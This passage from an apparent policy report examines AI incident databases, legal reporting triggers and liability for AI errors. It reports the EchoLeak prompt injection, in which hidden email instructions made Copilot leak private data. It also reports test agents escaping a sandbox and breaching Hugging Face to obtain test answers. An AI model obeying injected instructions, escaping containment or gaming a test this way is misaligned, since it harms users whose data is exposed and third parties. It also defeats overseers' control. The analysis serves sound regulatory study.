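| Neither developer nor deployer | 9% | 29% |

Richards and colleagues conclude that having an identifiable responsible party doesn't necessarily increase accountability, but the figures support this only weakly. Most incidents in the second row involved deepfakes by unknown people, so the responses came from victims, schools and legislators. These responses are evidence of public pressure, not accountability. The second row also includes only about 14 incidents with responses.

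Microsoft published a blog post after its chatbot Tay posted racist messages, but opened an inquiry within a month when it harmed an organisation. This is a single pair of cases, but it fits the authors' tentative finding that organisations get more substantial answers than individual users. Among incidents in which a government body had deployed a known developer's system, the authors found one response that described changes in practice. It came from the Detroit police, after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit.

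### Which harms companies disclose

Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, used these filings to find out which AI harms companies acknowledge as risks. They gathered 9,001 incidents from the three databases and 18,229 filings by 328 companies, and used language models to sort both into the same 24 types of risk. For 1,901 incidents, they could compare filings from before and after the event.

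In half of these cases, the companies had never disclosed the relevant type of risk. Filings covered 67% of "system failures", in which a system fails, makes errors or comes under attack, but only 2% of "social system harms", which include damage to public information and the concentration of power.

In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Filings by Alphabet, Google's parent company, mentioned the first type of risk but not the second. The chatbot's reply was plainly an error, but the search algorithms may have worked as Google intended, in which case they caused harm without a technical error to disclose.

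Alphabet had disclosed the risk beforehand for 66% of its system failures and none of its social system harms, so differences in candor between companies can't fully explain the pattern. Allmendinger and colleagues think companies disclose more about system failures because these can cost them money directly, while harm to the public at large rarely gives anyone a claim against them. They can't confirm this because they observed filings and not costs. Their sample also leaves out private companies.

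The 67% is generous, because a filing counted even if it named only the general type of risk. Companies reported the incident itself in fewer than 2% of all cases.

The coding was more consistent than in the test by Mengesha and colleagues. Agreement between the main language model and a human coder on 100 incidents had a kappa of 0.92. The researchers also compared two models over three runs. Agreement was 0.88 to 0.90 on the type of risk, but ranged from 0.66 to 0.84 on who had deployed the system. The databases can also differ on who counts as a deployer. In one case, the AIID lists hackers as deployers alongside Meta, whose AI system they had exploited.

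### "Cognitive errors" in AI agents

AI agents carry out tasks by using tools such as browsers, email accounts and payment systems. Ezell and colleagues propose sorting the causes of agent incidents into three groups. System factors are features of the agent, such as its training data and standing instructions. Contextual factors come from the task and surroundings, such as a misleading web page. "Cognitive errors" are the agent's failures to notice something, understand it, make a good choice or carry out that choice.

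They apply the scheme to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Researchers found that hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant reveal private data, and Microsoft fixed the flaw after they reported it. The failure of the software around the model to filter the instructions was a system factor, and the email was a contextual factor. The cognitive error is less certain, because Copilot may have mistaken the instructions for a genuine request, or identified them as malicious and complied anyway. Under the AIID's guide, EchoLeak would generally be an issue unless an attacker had used it against someone.

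Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive error" to mean only observable flaws in an agent's output or behaviour, and they stress that the term doesn't imply a human-like mind. Identifying a flaw still requires comparing what the agent did with the intended task, and people can disagree about whose intention counts. A shopping agent that manipulates a customer into buying something unsuitable has failed the customer, but it may have done what the shop wanted.

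The term "cognitive error" also gives the agent the role that older accident reports gave the pilot or driver. As with "human error", an investigator could stop at the agent's mistake and recommend retraining the model. The paper guards against this by treating cognitive errors as the last link in a chain that begins with system and contextual factors. But this chain doesn't go back as far as the one in the aviation scheme the paper cites as a model. The paper counts design choices as system factors but has no separate category for a rushed release or an understaffed safety team.

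*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) extends the proposal to attacks on agents, and also proposes recording changes to an agent's memory and the tasks it delegates to other agents. The paper notes that safety reports concern people harmed by an AI system, while security reports usually treat the system's operator as the victim. If an attacker hijacks a company's agent and steals customer data, the choice between a safety report and a security report could therefore affect whether the company appears as a cause of the harm or as the injured party.

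Both proposals need evidence that news reports rarely contain. To tell whether Copilot misread the hidden instructions or knowingly followed them, an investigator would want its activity logs and the reasoning it wrote out before acting, though that text doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and deployers keep such records and give them to investigators on request.

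## Which events the law requires companies to report

Public databases depend on what journalists and volunteers notice. A law can compel a company to disclose an event that nobody outside it has heard of, but only if the event meets the law's trigger for reporting. Existing laws use four kinds of trigger: a product malfunction, harm that the product may have caused, an event on a short list of catastrophic events, and any harm that occurs while the product is in use, whatever the cause.

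An imagined case shows how much it matters which events trigger a report. A hospital uses a model that reads brain scans and alerts doctors to strokes. According to its label, it finds 90% of them. It misses one patient's stroke, the doctor relies on the result and sends the patient home, and the patient dies. The model still finds 90% of strokes overall, so its performance matches its label.

### Malfunctions and deaths in US device law

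The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates scan-reading software as a medical device. Its reporting rules (21 CFR Part 803) apply to manufacturers, importers and "user facilities" such as hospitals.

The Code of Federal Regulations (*21 C.F.R. Subpart A*) defines a malfunction as a device's failure to "meet its performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended", and treats every claim on the label as a specification. The model performed at the 90% stated on its label, so it did not malfunction under the first half of the definition. One could argue that a missed stroke is a malfunction under the second half, since a stroke detector is intended to detect strokes. The manufacturer also writes the label, and if it had claimed only 80%, the model could get much worse before anyone had a malfunction to report.

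A single missed stroke can't show whether the model has got worse. If the model was labeled as finding 90% of strokes and began to find only 80%, it would miss twice as many as expected, but nothing in a patient's file would show whether that miss was one of the extra ones.

The patient's death separately triggers a duty to report. An older edition of the rules, Code of Federal Regulations (2002), covers any death in which a device "may have been a factor", and lists inadequate design, labelling and user error as well as malfunction. The manufacturer therefore has to report the death to the FDA within 30 calendar days of learning about it. The hospital has to report it to both the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days. The manufacturer is exempt only if someone qualified to judge, such as a doctor, reasonably concludes that the software did not contribute to the death.

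If the patient had recovered fully because another doctor caught the stroke in time, probably nobody would have had to report anything. A malfunction can be reportable without an injury if a recurrence could do serious harm. UTMB's *Medical Device Failure or Malfunction Policy Term Definition*, from a Texas university hospital, sets the threshold at a chance of death or serious injury that is "not remote". But a near miss within the published error rate causes no injury and, on the usual reading, is not a malfunction.

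### "Incident or malfunctioning" in the EU

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, broadly the companies that develop them, to report "serious incidents" to national authorities. A serious incident is an "incident or malfunctioning" that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these outcomes:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
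- a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The European Commission's *Article 73* gives providers at most 15 days to report an incident after they or the system's user become aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for infrastructure disruption or a widespread infringement.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets a malfunction as a failure to perform as intended or to match the performance in the provider's technical documentation. The draft lists "misclassifications" among its examples of incidents and malfunctions, which suggests that a single missed stroke counts as one or the other. But it also describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance, and a miss the provider predicted is hard to call a deviation. The draft doesn't specify which reading applies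 to expected errors.

It is clearer about causation, treating an error as a cause if the harm would probably not have occurred without it, even when a person made the final decision. In one example, which is almost the same as the imagined stroke case, a system wrongly classifies a patient as low risk and a doctor then overlooks a condition that would otherwise have been easy to identify. However, the duty to report does not cover unexpected errors by users, so a provider that blames the doctor may also be arguing that it had nothing to report.

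Despite that example, Article 73 would not cover the stroke. For AI medical devices, it requires reports only of fundamental-rights breaches and leaves deaths to the EU's Medical Device Regulation. That regulation defines an incident as a malfunction or deterioration in performance, a use error due to ergonomic features, inadequate information from the manufacturer, or an undesirable side-effect. A missed stroke doesn't clearly fit any of these categories if the software is missing strokes at its published rate. The companion regulation on laboratory tests exempts "expected erroneous results" if the manufacturer has documented and quantified them, though the manufacturer must report a significant increase in their frequency. The rules for scan-reading software contain no such exemption for wrong results, so a cautious manufacturer would report the death within ten days, though a less cautious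 one could argue that it doesn't have to.

The reporting duty in Article 73 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, as Pustozerova and colleagues note. But *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The postponed part includes the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Most systems already on the market by those dates will also stay outside the Act until their design changes significantly. It is therefore unclear how many providers Article 73 binds in practice today.

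The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a European army struck a school on the recommendation of such a system, Article 73 would not require the system's provider to report the strike.

Where the duty applies, the provider must follow its report with an investigation, including a risk assessment and corrective action. It must also tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. According to the draft guidance, software updates and changes to log files can count as such alterations. This requirement helps prevent a quick repair from destroying evidence. But the provider is investigating itself, and the article only specifies investigation of "the serious incident and the AI system concerned", which need not include factors such as how a hospital staffed its night shift.

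### Lists of catastrophic events

In July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions that required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Three US states have since passed laws aimed at frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful models. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow in January 2027. All three use the same definition of a "critical safety incident", which covers four events:

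- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), alters them or steals them, and a death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

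According to Sidhu and colleagues, developers in California have 15 days to report to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York allows 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

A catastrophic risk involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The missed stroke is far below this threshold, even if a frontier developer built the model. Missed strokes at 500 different hospitals would also fall below it, because each would be a separate incident.

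A high death toll alone doesn't make an event reportable either. More than 150 people died in the Minab school strike, and the targeting system ran partly on Anthropic's Claude. But the definition in California's SB 53 also requires particular kinds of conduct, such as helping to create a weapon of mass destruction or committing a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, and it excludes risks from lawful federal government activity. Anthropic would probably have had nothing to report even if Claude had contributed, although the strike's lawfulness is disputed.

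Another gap became apparent in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of agents built on two of its models, one of them unreleased. The test ran in a sandbox, a computing environment with no internet access, but the agents escaped through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the test answers. Arnold and Llerena (2026) conclude in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the state laws arguably did not require OpenAI to report the incident.

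Three of the four listed events require actual harm of a kind that did not occur. The fourth requires deception, but the agents may simply have used every means available to finish the task. They were being tested at the time, though the test was not designed to elicit an attack on a real company. The hardest condition to meet is a materially higher catastrophic risk, since the breach injured nobody and cost little. Arnold and Llerena object that a developer often can't tell whether these conditions hold until it has investigated, even though reports are meant to obtain that information.

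OpenAI disclosed the breach publicly and also told the EU's AI Office. A separate article of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to that office. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

A disclosure can lead to wider questions. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had, where the EU was affected, and how they had changed their safety practices. The state laws require little more than a date and a short summary. Arnold and Llerena want regulators to be able to ask questions that concern management as much as the model: how well a company had secured its sandbox, how long it took to notice a breach, and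 whether similar events had happened before.

### Crashes, whatever the cause

By contrast, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, requires companies to report certain crashes whether or not the software caused them. Its Standing General Order, issued in 2021 and amended in 2025, applies to manufacturers and operators if an automated driving or advanced driver-assistance system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. The 30-second window means they must also report crashes in which the system handed back control at the last moment. They have five days to report the most serious crashes.

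Had the order existed in 2018, it would have required Uber to report its crash in Tempe, because the software was driving and someone died. Uber knew both facts that night. Under a rule that covered only malfunctions, Uber could have argued that it had nothing to disclose, because its self-driving system had recorded no failure on that trip.

The table applies each rule to the missed stroke.

| Rule | Must anyone report the death? | Who reports, and how fast |
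|---|---|---|
| US medical device rules | Yes, because the device may have contributed | Manufacturer, 30 calendar days; hospital, ten working days |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Arguable, because the model performed as documented | Manufacturer, ten days, if the duty applies |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | No, unless fundamental rights are involved | – |
| California, New York and Illinois | No, because it isn't a listed event | – |
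| US road safety order | No, because it covers only vehicles | – |

If a rule like the road safety order covered hospitals, the death would be reportable simply because the software had read the scan.

### What ends up in the reports

A broad reporting duty doesn't guarantee informative reports. The FDA publishes device reports in a database called MAUDE, and whoever files a report chooses whether to label it a death, an injury or a malfunction. *Reporting of Death in US Food and Drug Administration Medical Device Adverse Event Reports in Categories Other Than Death* (Lalani, Kunwar and colleagues, 2021) estimates that about 23% of reports describing a death were filed under another label or none, based on a software search of the written descriptions for signs that a patient had died. The label matters because FDA staff review every report in the death category but not every report in the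 others. The study covered medical devices in general, so the figure for AI devices may differ.

In *More than algorithms*, Lyell, Wang and colleagues (2023) analysed 266 MAUDE reports about devices that use machine learning. They classified 93% as problems with the device and 7% as problems with how people used it. The use problems were about four times as likely to have harmed someone. Mistakes in use may really be more dangerous, or people may report faulty devices even when nobody is hurt but report mistakes in use only after a patient is injured. Either way, an analyst who only counted reports would conclude that the device was nearly always the problem, and could overlook the use problems even though they were more likely to involve harm.

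Most of the 266 reports concerned the data going into the algorithm, such as poor images, rather than the algorithm itself. A wrong answer from a good image is harder to notice because someone has to find out the right answer first. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) examined 943 reports linked to AI devices and judged the reporting system inadequate for assessing the devices' safety, partly because of missing information and categories that fit AI poorly.

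Reuters examined surgical AI in *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries and misidentified body parts* (2026). One case was TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. Before the manufacturer added machine learning in 2021, the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Afterwards it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, and at least ten people were injured. The company that now owns TruDi replied that the reports show only that the system was in use during an operation that went wrong, and that no credible evidence links the AI to any injury.

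The company is right about what the reports can establish, but its reply would apply to almost any system that collects reports before the cause is known. The increase is a reason to investigate, but as with the counts in incident databases, showing that the software got worse would require knowing at least the number of operations in each period.

### How broad a trigger should be

One argument for narrow triggers is that they limit the number of reports. The Commission's draft guidance describes the focus on *serious* incidents as a filter that keeps authorities from receiving a flow of reports that require no action. Staff reading thousands of trivial reports may miss an important one. Sidhu and colleagues describe a similar problem inside companies, where automated monitoring can produce more alerts than people have time to check. Broad triggers can also be unfair to a manufacturer, because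 the public may read a report as an accusation.

Some invented figures for the stroke model show how much harm could go unreported under a narrow trigger. Suppose that in one year the model reads the scans of 5,000 people who are having strokes. It finds 4,500 of the strokes, and 450 of those patients (10%) die. It misses the other 500, which matches the miss rate on its label, and 75 of those patients (15%) die. If the two groups were otherwise alike, 50 of the 75 would have died even if the model had found their strokes, so the misses caused about 25 deaths.

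| Trigger | Deaths reported |
|---|---|
| Malfunction | 0 |
| Listed catastrophe | 0 |
| Death that the error probably caused | Possibly 0 |
| Death in which the software may have been a factor | 75 |
| Any death of a stroke patient whose scan the software read | 525 |

For each of the 75 patients in the third row, the chance that the miss made the difference is about one in three. Under a more-likely-than-not test, a company could in good faith decline to report any of them, and 25 deaths would go unrecorded. In practice, some files would contain better evidence, for example that a patient had arrived early enough for treatment. The AI Act also sets a lower threshold for deaths, requiring a report as soon as the provider suspects a causal link.

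A regulator learns of the deaths in both groups only under the last trigger, and it would also need to know how many patients were in each group to see that 15% died in one and 10% in the other. Even then, the comparison could mislead, because the strokes that software misses may be smaller and less deadly than the ones it finds. Still, these figures could lead a regulator to ask whether 90% was good enough, which no single report would do.

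This rule would produce seven times as many reports as the "may have been a factor" rule, and 450 of the 525 would concern patients whose strokes the software had found. That would be wasteful if each report required an investigation, but not if each were a line in a monthly file that the hospital's computers produced automatically. Arnold and Llerena similarly propose broad triggers for reports that take little work and narrow triggers for more onerous disclosures. They suggest periodic, aggregated or anonymous reporting to limit the burden. They also warn against tying the duty to a company's own risk assessments unless the law sets minimum standards for them, because a company could otherwise avoid reporting by assessing less.

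A malfunction trigger is still useful alongside a broad one because it can catch a dangerous fault before anyone is hurt. But when a model has a published error rate, the trigger works only if someone counts the errors. The EU's rule for laboratory tests requires manufacturers to report expected errors only when they become significantly more frequent, so manufacturers must at least count them. That rule would not reveal the 25 deaths in the example, because the model's error rate never rose.

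## Error, defect and negligence in civil liability

The family of a patient whose stroke the software missed would normally have to sue for compensation, because a report to a regulator doesn't provide any. Calling the missed stroke an "error" could help either side. A claimant can treat an error as evidence that the product was unsafe, while a defendant can argue that everyone knew the product made mistakes and that this one was nobody's fault.

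### Negligence and three kinds of defect

Someone who sues for negligence must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and through that failure caused a kind of harm the law compensates. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as an inequality. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L the size of that harm.

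A known error rate can help a claimant show negligence, though courts rarely do the kind of calculation that follows. Suppose a hospital's software clears 10,000 scans a year and misses 40 strokes, and one miss in 20 leads to a death. Having a doctor check each scan would catch half the misses and cost $30 a scan. For $300,000 a year, the hospital would save about one life. US regulators value a life at more than $10 million when assessing safety rules, so a hospital that skipped the second check would struggle to show that it had taken reasonable care. On this argument, the hospital was at fault for relying on the software alone when it knew how often the software was wrong.

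Product liability is a separate basis for claims, mainly against producers. The claimant has to prove that the product had a defect, meaning that it wasn't safe enough, but often doesn't have to prove fault. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential 1998 summary of American law, distinguishes three kinds of defect.

| Kind of defect | Test | Would the missed stroke qualify? |
|---|---|---|
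| Manufacturing | The unit departs from its intended design, however careful the producer was | Only if this hospital's copy was corrupted or wrongly installed |
| Design | A reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk | Only if, for example, a lower threshold would have caught more strokes at an acceptable cost |
| Warning | Reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk | Only if the label left something out, such as a higher miss rate for one group of patients |

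A wrong output from a model that works as designed doesn't fit easily into any row. A claimant could compare it to a cracked bottle from a good production line, since the developer wanted a correct answer and the patient got a wrong one. That would make it a manufacturing defect, the easiest kind to prove because the producer's care is no defence. But every copy of the model would have given the same answer to the same scan, and its developer knew it would miss about one stroke in ten, so a court would probably treat the case as one about design or warnings. The claimant would have more to prove, but the court would also have to examine how the developer chose the threshold and training data.

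### When a malfunction is evidence of a defect

Under the American malfunction doctrine, a jury may infer that a product was defective even when it failed so badly that nobody can identify the defect. The Restatement requires that the event be of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect, and that other causes weren't solely responsible. In *Speller v. Sears* (2003), New York's highest court let a family sue over a fatal house fire that they said had begun in a refrigerator's wiring. The defendants blamed a grease fire on the stove, so the family had to offer evidence that the stove wasn't the cause, though they didn't have to identify the faulty wire.

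The doctrine can apply to software. In 2013 a federal judge in California allowed a claim that a Toyota had kept accelerating while its driver braked, although her experts couldn't identify the exact software fault. Toyota denied that there was one. Proving that "the car malfunctioned" can therefore help a claimant, even though an engineer would learn very little from it.

It is much less useful against a system with a known error rate. Suppose the stroke software normally misses 10% of strokes but has deteriorated at one hospital in ten, where it now misses 20%. Out of 1,000 strokes spread evenly among the hospitals, it misses 20 at the hospitals where it has deteriorated and 90 at the others. A single miss therefore has only an 18% chance (20 in 110) of coming from a deteriorated copy, so a jury couldn't reasonably infer a defect from it. Thirty misses in 150 strokes at one hospital would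 be stronger evidence, because that is twice the expected number, but the family would need the hospital's records to discover the pattern.

### The new European directive

European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) addresses this problem of evidence. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and its definition of a product includes software. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but courts must presume a defect in three situations:

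- The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence after the claimant has made a plausible case.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage.
- An "obvious malfunction" caused the damage during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances.

The defendant can rebut each presumption. The European Union's recitals, which explain the rules, describe an obvious malfunction using the example of a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. A self-driving car that steers into a wall would probably count too, but diagnostic software that misses a stroke probably wouldn't, since even good software misses some.

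The family would have a better chance under two other provisions. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect, a causal link or both, a court must presume whichever of these the claimant shows to be likely. Under the recitals, machine learning is one source of such difficulty, and the claimant needn't explain how the system works. Courts must also consider any failure by a product "whose very purpose is to prevent damage", such as a smoke alarm. A lawyer could argue that a stroke alert is that kind of product.

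The directive also limits the use of error as a defence. Producers can't exclude liability by contract, which removes one form of what Cooper and colleagues call ownership without liability. A warning alone can't make a defective product safe. A producer also can't reduce what it owes the victim by blaming someone else's mistake, such as a doctor's, unless the victim was also at fault. Foreseeable use includes lapses of concentration by people operating machinery. If these rules had covered the Tempe crash, Uber could not have avoided liability for a defective car merely by proving that its operator was watching television.

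A producer has a defence if the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover. A published error rate weakens this defence, because a company can't easily call the same mistake both a known limitation and an undiscoverable defect. A company whose model behaves unexpectedly may have a stronger case, but under the directive's recitals, manufacturers are responsible for harm from products designed with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour. The defence also varies by country. According to the law firm Reed Smith's survey *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Finland will continue to exclude it, and Germany will keep it, apart from an existing exception for genetic engineering.

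Many countries are late in passing the national laws needed to implement the directive. In late summer, Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Austria's parliament still had no government bill on 4 December (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). In countries that miss the deadline, judges must read existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but a claimant generally can't enforce the directive directly against a company.

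### What the directive leaves out

Under the directive, people can claim compensation for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of private data. Discrimination, invasions of privacy and purely financial losses don't trigger liability by themselves. A student wrongly accused of cheating or a claimant wrongly accused of benefit fraud would usually have to rely on other laws, even if the error was obvious.

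The AI Liability Directive would have helped some of these people by letting courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. Claimants would still have had to show fault. The European Commission proposed the directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

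In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that "if a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative". Her comparison best fits harms that the product directive already covers. The centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the EU has a full rulebook in the AI Act. But that Act mainly regulates companies and gives injured people no general right to compensation. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviews Brando Benifei, another supporter of new rules, about the difficulty of assigning responsibility among the many companies behind one system.

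It is also unclear when a wrong answer is a software defect and when it is only false information. According to the recitals, information isn't a product. In 2021, under the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a newspaper wasn't a defective product even though it had printed a health tip that mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice injured her foot. A chatbot that gave the same advice would be software, but its maker could argue that the harm came from the information.

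### Known errors as a defence

In the best-known American case, OpenAI successfully argued that its users knew ChatGPT made mistakes. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued the company because ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist, Frederick Riehl, that Walters had been accused of embezzling from a gun rights group. According to Tedone (2026), a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 on three independent grounds: the output didn't convey facts to a reader in Riehl's position, Walters hadn't shown fault, and he couldn't show any recoverable damages.

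The ruling depended heavily on the facts of the case, which *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, sets out. Riehl had seen OpenAI's warnings, knew from experience that ChatGPT invented things, and established within 90 minutes that it had done so here. Walters conceded that he had lost nothing. He argued that it was negligent to release a chatbot known to produce falsehoods, but the judge answered that this would be "a standard of strict liability, not negligence". To prove negligence, Walters needed evidence of what a careful company would have done differently, and he offered none.

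That reasoning is sound as an account of negligence, but it could turn the fact that errors are known into a very broad defence. Goldman, a law professor, points out that if warnings are always enough, lawsuits over chatbot falsehoods are pointless. He also notes that OpenAI largely sets the industry standard a court would use to judge whether it took enough care.

A Canadian tribunal had reached the opposite result in February 2024 in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. The airline's actual policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, ruled out applying after travel. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot and that Moffatt could have followed the link. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, reasoning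 that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate and that customers had no reason to check one part of its website against another. The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. But its reasoning is instructive because it could decide the case while knowing almost nothing about how the chatbot worked. The airline's own policy page showed that the chatbot's answer was wrong, so nobody had to find a bug.

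On 28 May 2026, a Munich court ruled in a case about Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear with search results. An overview had wrongly described a publishing house as running subscription scams, according to *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026). Google argued that users could check the linked sources and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges answered that the overview was a self-contained statement and gave readers no sign that it might be unreliable, Connor reports for the broadcaster DW. According to the published headnotes to the judgment (LG München I, 2026), such overviews are Google's own content, so the company can't claim the legal protection available to search engines that merely list other people's pages.

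| | *Walters* | *Moffatt* | Munich |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did a reader believe the false answer? | No | Yes | The court looked at what readers would understand |
| Did the claimant prove a loss? | No | Yes, the fare difference | Not needed |
| Did the claimant have to show fault? | Yes, and failed | Yes, and succeeded | No |
| Result | No liability | Damages | Order to stop making the claims |

Much of the difference comes from the remedies sought. Walters wanted damages for something that had already happened, while the publisher wanted Google to stop, which German courts can order without finding fault. The ruling was interim, and Google said it would appeal. SKW Schwarz, a law firm, compares the ruling with a second German decision that took a different approach, though both courts considered whether people would understand the output as the provider's own statement.

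American courts haven't settled the question either. In July 2026 a Delaware Superior Court judge refused to dismiss *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), in which a conservative activist alleges that Google's chatbot spread false accusations of sexual assault about him. Claims Journal (2026) reports that the judge called the dispute "a new frontier for defamation law". The ruling means only that the case can continue.

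### Why claimants now sue over design

Many people who sue chatbot companies over deaths and mental illness attribute the harm to the product's design rather than to a wrong answer. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT's lack of safeguards led it to deepen a man's delusions and encourage him to attempt suicide. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had presented ChatGPT as safe when it wasn't. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) observe in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that many of the claims resemble those that states had just settled with Meta over teenagers' use of social media.

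An earlier ruling shows why this approach is attractive. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother sue Character.AI, a maker of companion chatbots, over her son's suicide. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in its conversations. A lawsuit about missing age checks or a tendency to agree with users largely avoids the arguments that a lawsuit about one harmful sentence invites, over free speech and whether information is a product. A general warning that the chatbot makes mistakes is also a weaker defense when the complaint is that the chatbot had no means of responding to a suicidal user.

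The design claim can widen the investigation too, because the claimant can seek records of what the company tested, which safeguards it considered and why it rejected them. But the claimant has to show that a different design would probably have prevented the harm, which is difficult when the person was already ill. OpenAI also argues, in a case about a mass shooting at Florida State University, that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

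Some claimants still base their claims on errors. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a man who alleges that inaccurate medical advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. Unlike Walters, he says he believed the chatbot and was injured by it, so OpenAI's warnings may protect the company less.

### The Post Office and the computer that was presumed right

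In these cases, the injured person wants a court to recognise an error or a bad design, and the company resists. The British Post Office scandal shows what can happen when an institution far more powerful than its opponents denies any error.

From 1999 the Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu, in branches run by self-employed subpostmasters. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office expected the subpostmaster to make up the difference. Subpostmasters' contracts made them responsible for losses caused by their own "negligence, carelessness or error". The Post Office treated Horizon's figures as the standard, so a fault in the software looked like a fault or theft by the subpostmaster. More than 900 people were convicted in cases that relied on Horizon, about 700 of them prosecuted by the Post Office itself.

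Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, asked the Post Office for help with unexplained shortfalls. The Post Office sued him for about £26,000. He couldn't afford a lawyer, and in 2007 a judge concluded that Horizon had been working properly and that he or his assistants must have caused the losses by error. The court also ordered him to pay the Post Office's costs of about £321,000, and he went bankrupt.

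Such cases were harder to defend because courts presumed that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't. Until 2000, anyone in England and Wales who relied on computer evidence in a criminal trial had to show that the computer had been operating properly. Parliament repealed this rule because it was burdensome, and courts returned to the presumption. Parliament had already dropped a similar requirement for civil cases. The presumption is sensible for a breathalyser or a cash register whose faults are easy to spot. But Horizon's faults were in software and error logs that subpostmasters couldn't see, so they could do little to produce the evidence they needed.

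The presumption was only one of the causes. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions because the Post Office had failed to properly investigate Horizon's reliability and disclose the problems it knew about. A better rule would have helped little against a prosecutor that withheld evidence. Two years earlier, 555 subpostmasters had won a High Court ruling that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls, and in 2024 Parliament overturned hundreds of convictions at once.

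In 2021 a group of lawyers and computer scientists, including the barrister Paul Marshall, recommended a two-stage test. Anyone relying on a computer record would first have to disclose the system's known bugs, error logs and security standards. If these revealed a problem, that party would have to prove that the problem hadn't affected the record. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on changing the presumption in criminal cases. It distinguished records that software generates, like Horizon's accounts, from ordinary digital material such as text messages. Courts could hardly process such material if every item needed expert proof.

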